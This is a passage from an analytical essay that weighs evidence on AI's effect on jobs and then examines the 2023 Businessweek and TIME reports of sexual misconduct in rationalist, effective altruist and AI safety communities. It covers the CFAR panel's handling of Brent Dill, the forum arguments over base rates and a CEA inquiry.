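The layoff count averages about 5,000 a month. Goldman's own model, which is meant to capture the wider effect, put the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 a month as of June 2026. Lichtenberg concludes that the building boom is AI's biggest measurable effect on hiring so far. This is reasonable if limited to measurable effects, because builders show up in the statistics more readily than people who weren't hired.

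The reasons employers give for job cuts are another problem. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that companies cited AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less able to replace workers in those five months, so the drop has other causes. A few large announcements may dominate a single month, and executives may have found AI a more attractive explanation in the spring than in the autumn.

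Executives who overhired or whose sales are falling have a reason to blame layoffs on AI, because it makes cutbacks sound like modernization, while those who fear a public backlash have a reason not to mention it. Timing also obscures why companies cut jobs. Companies have historically saved layoffs caused by automation for downturns, according to Goldman research described in Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). In a recession, they could truthfully blame the economy for cuts that automation had made possible years earlier.

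A company that dismisses people "because of AI" may be doing so either because a model now does their work or because it needs the money for data centers. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, the money for them was going to AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, cautions against assuming that the jobs were automated, and cites a report that workers who use AI put in 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. But longer hours don't show that people get less done, and people who were already busy may be more likely to use AI.

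### From one workplace to the economy

Nvidia and Abilene are a small sample, and neither involves an employer replacing its staff. Businessweek addressed that more directly in its 2025 collection of workers' own accounts and its 2026 issue on graduates. But even an accurate account of one workplace can't show what AI is doing to employment as a whole.

The workplace a reporter visits may be unusual. According to Census figures that Goldman cites, about 25% of American business establishments used AI in late 2026, but the share was above 60% in computing and publishing. A reporter who visits a software company is therefore seeing an industry that uses AI far more than most others. Also, if a company cuts 500 jobs and a rival that uses AI better hires 400 people, a story about the first company can be true but exaggerate the national loss. Nobody can observe how many people the company would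 have employed without AI, either.

Researchers with much more data face the same problem. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes studies that disagree. One used records from the payroll company ADP and found little change in employment for older workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Another used a public survey and found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations than elsewhere, but the survey was too small to examine narrow age groups closely. A third found that job postings had fallen more in exposed occupations, though the decline began in 2022, either before ChatGPT's release or within weeks of it.

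Averages can also hide a serious problem for a small group. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reported that unemployment among new graduates had reached 5.6% in early 2026. AI may be only part of the reason. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a separate Stanford study from August, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below where it would otherwise have been. Both can happen without mass layoffs if companies keep experienced staff and stop hiring beginners. Goldman expects this "low-hire, low-fire" pattern to last another year, as Lichtenberg reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*.

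A reporter can find out things that an economist working from totals can't. Human resources executives say that AI's effects show up more in merged roles and avoided hiring, according to SIEPR. Such decisions leave few traces in public data, but a reporter inside a company can ask who made them and compare the old recruitment plan with the new one. The national construction figure would count the workers at Abilene but couldn't show that many had flown in from elsewhere, or that the developer had promised only 357 permanent jobs. A reporter who returned after the crews left could find out whether those jobs exist and who got them.

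## Testimony: the 2023 investigation of misconduct and its reception

Most of what Ellen Huet described in her 2023 investigation happened in private, so readers have to judge it largely by what people say they remember. In the story, which went online on March 7, she claimed that sexual harassment and abuse were "distressingly common" among rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers, and that people used the prospect of an AI catastrophe to excuse them. Her evidence is stronger on whether particular incidents happened than on how often or why they did.

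### What the women alleged

Huet drew on interviews with eight women, who described casual misogyny throughout the social scene. Five women alleged that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them, and some of the five spoke anonymously because they feared retribution.

The accusations differ greatly in seriousness. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, an AI researcher at Google, described men at EA meetups who made advances to her though they already had partners, and who lectured her that monogamy was outdated. Angela Pang alleges that someone in the community assaulted her, at first admitted wrongdoing and later denied it. A woman Huet doesn't name alleges that a prominent AI researcher sexually abused her. She says she lost job offers and speaking engagements after she confronted him.

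The feature opens with Sonia Joseph's teenage love of Harry Potter fan fiction. Joseph moved to the Bay Area to work in AI. She alleges that an AI researcher she dated there committed sexual misconduct against her, and she filed a police report. She says people questioned her mental health to discredit her. She later moved to Canada and continued working in AI.

Some of the evidence for the second claim also comes from Joseph, who says that when she asked about stories of misconduct by male leaders, her peers treated the misconduct as a minor flaw next to the threat of an AI apocalypse. The unnamed woman says people told her that allegations like hers held back AI safety. Rochelle Shen, a startup founder who used to run a group house, recalls a mediator telling her, "You don't want to ruin his career."

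The first two excuses depend on beliefs about AI, but Shen's mediator could have said the same thing in a law firm or a church. Even the first two don't show that fear of AI made abuse more frequent. The fear may only have given people a grander reason to ignore complaints they would have ignored anyway. None of the accounts bear on whether advanced AI is dangerous, because people can be right about a risk and still treat their colleagues badly.

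Some parts of this testimony are easier to check than others. Often only two people know what happened in a bedroom, but decisions to withdraw a job offer or cancel a talk involve other people and leave emails. A reporter can confirm that an invitation was canceled, although the organizers may deny that the accusation was the reason.

### The CFAR panel and Jessica Taylor's posts

Huet's best-documented case involves Brent Dill, who volunteered and worked for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Bay Area nonprofit that teaches rationalist techniques. In 2018 two people alleged that he had abused them while they were in relationships with him. Both had been 19, and he was about twice their age. They said he had used drugs and emotional manipulation to pressure them into extreme sadomasochistic scenarios. Dill didn't respond to Huet's requests for comment.

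A CFAR panel of one employee and two outside volunteers had already investigated earlier claims against Dill and largely cleared him. Its summary, which Huet quoted, called him an "ally" who had "a sense of heroic responsibility". In April 2018 the panel advised against banning him, and CFAR's leaders agreed.

CFAR later published its own explanation of what went wrong. The panel had left the allegations out of its report to protect people's privacy, so the leaders accepted its advice without reading what Dill had allegedly done. In September three posts on the website Medium made the accusations public. The panel's files had already contained most of the information in the first post. CFAR then banned Dill provisionally, disbanded the panel and apologized. It later called its original response "terribly inadequate".

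CFAR had no reason to exaggerate its own failure, so its account is strong evidence about how it handled the complaints. It is weaker evidence about Dill's conduct, because CFAR said it would have imposed a provisional ban for any allegation of this kind, proven or not. The panel's summary is also some of the strongest written evidence for Huet's second claim, since the panel's members praised Dill's usefulness to the cause while judging complaints against him. But the lines she quoted are about his value to CFAR and the community and don't mention AI.

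Jessica Taylor's story is also documented in writing, but it concerns mental illness, not sexual misconduct. Taylor worked from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organization that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Her work sometimes involved imagining the worst suffering that AI could inflict. In 2017 she spent three weeks in the hospital with delusions that she was "intrinsically evil" and had destroyed much of the world.

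In a LessWrong post, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor wrote that she had published little about those years largely because she was afraid. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, she described her psychotic break, in which she imagined herself creating hell, as "a natural extension" of her group's thinking about unlikely but terrible outcomes. Huet reported that she had also taken psychedelics. A single case isn't enough to separate the effects of the job, the drugs and an illness that might have come anyway.

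A commenter writing as Taylor's former employer accepted that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. Another person claimed that at least four people who had worked with MIRI or CFAR had experienced psychosis, and an insider replied that they had no idea who these people were. Huet wrote that several people in Taylor's circle had similar episodes and that two people had died by suicide, one in 2018 and one in 2021. Taylor's posts are good evidence of how she understood her own illness, but the wider pattern depends on cases that outsiders can't easily check.

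### TIME's earlier report

TIME had reported many of these complaints a month before Huet did. In *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (2023), seven women connected to EA alleged misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. TIME interviewed more than 30 people and corroborated the women's accounts with others involved, people the women had confided in soon afterward, and documents and screenshots from the time.

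Joseph, Gopalakrishnan and Shen appear in both articles, so TIME's seven women and Huet's eight don't add up to 15 independent accounts. The number of accused men is even harder to work out, because both magazines left most of them unnamed and more than one woman may have accused the same man.

The Businessweek and TIME articles seem to describe the same dinner. Joseph told Huet that at a dinner when she was 22, a startup founder of about 40 defended sexual relationships between adult men and 12-year-old girls. She alleges that he then followed her home, insisted on staying the night, and slept on her living room floor. In TIME's account, Joseph was also 22, and a man nearly twice her age made a similar argument at a Japanese restaurant in New York.

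TIME dated the dinner to 2018 and found a roommate who confirmed that Joseph had talked about it. This doesn't confirm what the man said, but it makes it much less likely that Joseph invented the story for a reporter. TIME connects the man to EA, while Huet connects him to the rationalists. If he is the same man, the same dinner has counted against two different movements.

TIME's most detailed case shows how a group can find reasons to dismiss a complaint. In late 2021 a woman accused a man who helped run a shared house in San Francisco of sexual misconduct. About a third of the residents were effective altruists. The house's co-leader took the complaint seriously and made one of her own, and both women say the other residents turned on her. The man denied both allegations and said the first came only after a messy breakup. The police confirmed that the women had filed reports but wouldn't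 release them.

The residents discussed the matter in a shared document, where one wrote that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, which meant a 27% to 96% chance "that you are living with someone who has done something horrible". Those percentages match a group of 31. If each person has a 1% chance of being an offender, the chance that all 31 are innocent is 0.99^31, or about 73%. If each has a 10% chance, it falls to about 4%.

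If each person's chance is independent of the others', the calculation correctly gives the chance, before anybody has complained, that some member of a large household is an offender. It doesn't apply to the residents' decision, because they had to judge one man after two women had accused him, and his chance of being an offender was no longer the same as everyone else's.

They brought in a mediator. Two participants recall that she worried aloud about the man's career, and one says she told them never to go to the police. The mediator told TIME that her words had been misrepresented, that she believed the women, and that she often advises against involving the police because doing so can retraumatize people. The man eventually resigned as co-leader.

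### The argument on the forums

Readers soon posted Huet's article on LessWrong and the EA Forum. One critic who knew the Bay Area groups firsthand objected that Huet hadn't dated most of the incidents, which made old misconduct look current. For example, the critic said no MIRI researcher had suffered a psychotic break in about a decade. Someone replied that Huet had clearly dated Taylor's hospitalization to 2017, less than six years earlier.

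The objection was fair despite the bad example, because Huet wrote in the present tense that abuse was common, and undated cases can't establish that. But some of the events were recent. The dispute over the San Francisco house began in late 2021, and Gopalakrishnan described her experiences on the EA Forum in November 2022. She removed her post after many readers voted it down.

Critics also said Huet had left out what happened to the accused. She did report Dill's ban, but several commenters thought they recognized one of the men she hadn't named and said various groups had already excluded him. Those identifications were guesses, but if they were right, the omission matters, because a reader would naturally assume the community had done nothing.

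Others replied that exclusion had been slow and partial. CFAR had banned Dill only after the public accusations, and one commenter said that some people with poor judgment had kept their positions. In 2020, an organizer invited the man the critics had in mind to speak at an online meetup, not knowing about his bans.

One commenter argued that a woman who met with retaliation has good reason to stay anonymous, while one whose community supported her has less to fear from giving a reporter details, so the cases that outsiders can look up may be the ones the community handled best. Another commenter added that some anonymous women may never have reported anything to the community, which would have given it no chance to respond. Either way, nobody can infer from the identifiable cases how the community treated the other women.

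The longest argument was about the base rate, meaning how common such misconduct is in a comparable population. Several critics cited an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander argues that a writer can find enough true examples of almost any bad behavior in a large group to fill an article, even if the group behaves better than average. One critic concluded that Huet's list was no evidence about whether rationalists were worse than other people.

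Defenders of the article replied that victims report only a small share of sexual assaults, so there were probably many more cases than the known ones. Critics reasonably answered that underreporting affects every group and changes the comparison only if it is worse in this one. It might be worse, since the same small circle controls many of the jobs and grants, and any later survey would miss women who had left. But people who pride themselves on speaking frankly might also report more than others do, and neither side had data to settle the question.

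A better reply was that the base rate doesn't matter for some questions. If an organization clears a man without its leaders learning what he allegedly did, it has failed, even if every other nonprofit in California does the same. One commenter drew a comparison with the Catholic Church's abuse scandals, where the cover-ups would have been wrong however common child abuse was elsewhere. Others said that people who claim to reason better than everyone else shouldn't be satisfied with being average.

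But Huet's claim about fear of AI needs a comparison. As another commenter pointed out, if rationalists behave no worse than the people they mostly come from, such as software engineers, there is no extra abuse for fear of AI to explain. Her witnesses can show that some people used AI as an excuse, but not that women would have been safer in a similar group with no interest in the end of the world.

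Women were divided in their responses. One alignment researcher said she had never experienced anything remotely like sexual misconduct in the community and thought the article was extremely biased. Another woman said she was tired of people discounting positive reports from women while old scandals got all the publicity. A third, also an AI researcher, said she had experienced abuse in these communities and that the reaction on LessWrong made her want to stop visiting the site. A woman in EA said she had not been sexually harassed but that casual sexism had demoralized her, and that the remarks in Huet's article felt very familiar.

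These accounts don't contradict each other. One commenter observed that abusers tend to choose isolated people and behave well toward everyone else. A woman can therefore work happily for years beside a man who has hurt somebody. Her experience and that of a woman who left are each evidence about their own part of the community.

### One commenter's arithmetic

One LessWrong commenter argued that women in these groups could face more harassment even if the men were no worse than other men. If 1% of men harass women, a group of 900 men and 100 women has 9 harassers. An evenly split group of the same size has 5 harassers and 500 women. The first group has nine times as many harassers per woman.

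The ninefold difference comes entirely from the ratio of men to women, which is nine to one in the first group and one to one in the second. Replacing the 1% with any other percentage would not change it. But 10% women is an extreme assumption for EA. TIME cited a 2020 survey in which more than 70% of the movement's members were male, and at exactly 70% the difference shrinks to a factor of 2.3.

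| Share of men in a group of 1,000 | Harassers | Women | Harassers per 100 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 100 | 9 |
| 70% | 7 | 300 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 500 | 1 |

The calculation also assumes that each harasser targets the same number of women however many are present. If he instead harasses a fixed share of the women he meets, each woman's risk is proportional to the number of men, which is 9 in the first group and 5 in the second, so her risk is only 1.8 times as high in the first. A few men may also be responsible for most of the harassment, in which case an average is a poor guide to the risk at any particular house or meetup.

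The commenter made up the 1% for illustration and acknowledged that men in the community might be more or less likely to harass women than men elsewhere are, so the arithmetic doesn't measure anything about the real community. But a shortage of women is still a possible alternative to Huet's explanation, because it could make women's experience worse even if beliefs about AI played no part.

### The missing survey

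The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the EA movement, was already looking for better data when Huet's article appeared. Julia Wise, who handled complaints there, told TIME that she had received about 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. EA has no membership list, so this total of roughly 140 can't be converted into a rate per member.

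In December 2022, after women had posted on the EA Forum about bad experiences, members of CEA's community health team began a broader project on how women, non-binary people and trans people fared in the movement. Low, Oak and Grabowski (2023) announced it on February 14, after TIME's article and three weeks before Huet's, in *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women...* They planned to start with existing surveys, conference feedback and complaints to their team. They said they were open to finding that things were "really bad" or that they weren't.

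Some readers objected to the plan because people who leave a movement over harassment stop answering its surveys, so the data would miss many of those with the most to report. Readers also objected that CEA would be investigating a community whose reputation it had an interest in protecting. Several wanted an outside firm, and one cited the independent investigators who had surveyed and interviewed people about sexual misconduct in Antarctic research. Another worried that outsiders wouldn't know the community well enough to ask the right questions, and hoped that Rethink Priorities, a research organization close to EA, would run a survey.

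One reader asked whether the team would go easier on a man whose work was valuable, which is close to what Huet alleged about the community. In April, Catherine Low replied in the comments on the post she wrote with colleagues. She said that if the team had good reason to believe someone had committed assault, he could not attend CEA events, however valuable his work. She added that the team had made about five exceptions in seven years, for instance when the victim didn't want action or when the assault was long ago and the man no longer seemed dangerous.

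If the misconduct was minor or the team had only rumors, and the people running an event or awarding a grant saw a lot of value in someone and still wanted to go ahead, the team would try to reduce the risk, perhaps by talking to the person. Usefulness could therefore count in a person's favor in less serious cases. Many employers probably do the same without announcing it, but the organization's own account gives Huet's witnesses some support.

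In November 2025 a reader asked what had become of the project. Low answered that the team had finished it, using existing data, new interviews and research on other communities. The team had written a long internal document and sent recommendations to EA organizations and groups, but had not published a write-up on the forum "for some bureaucratic reasons". Low didn't mention a new survey, so even the internal document may not contain the base rate that Huet's critics asked for.
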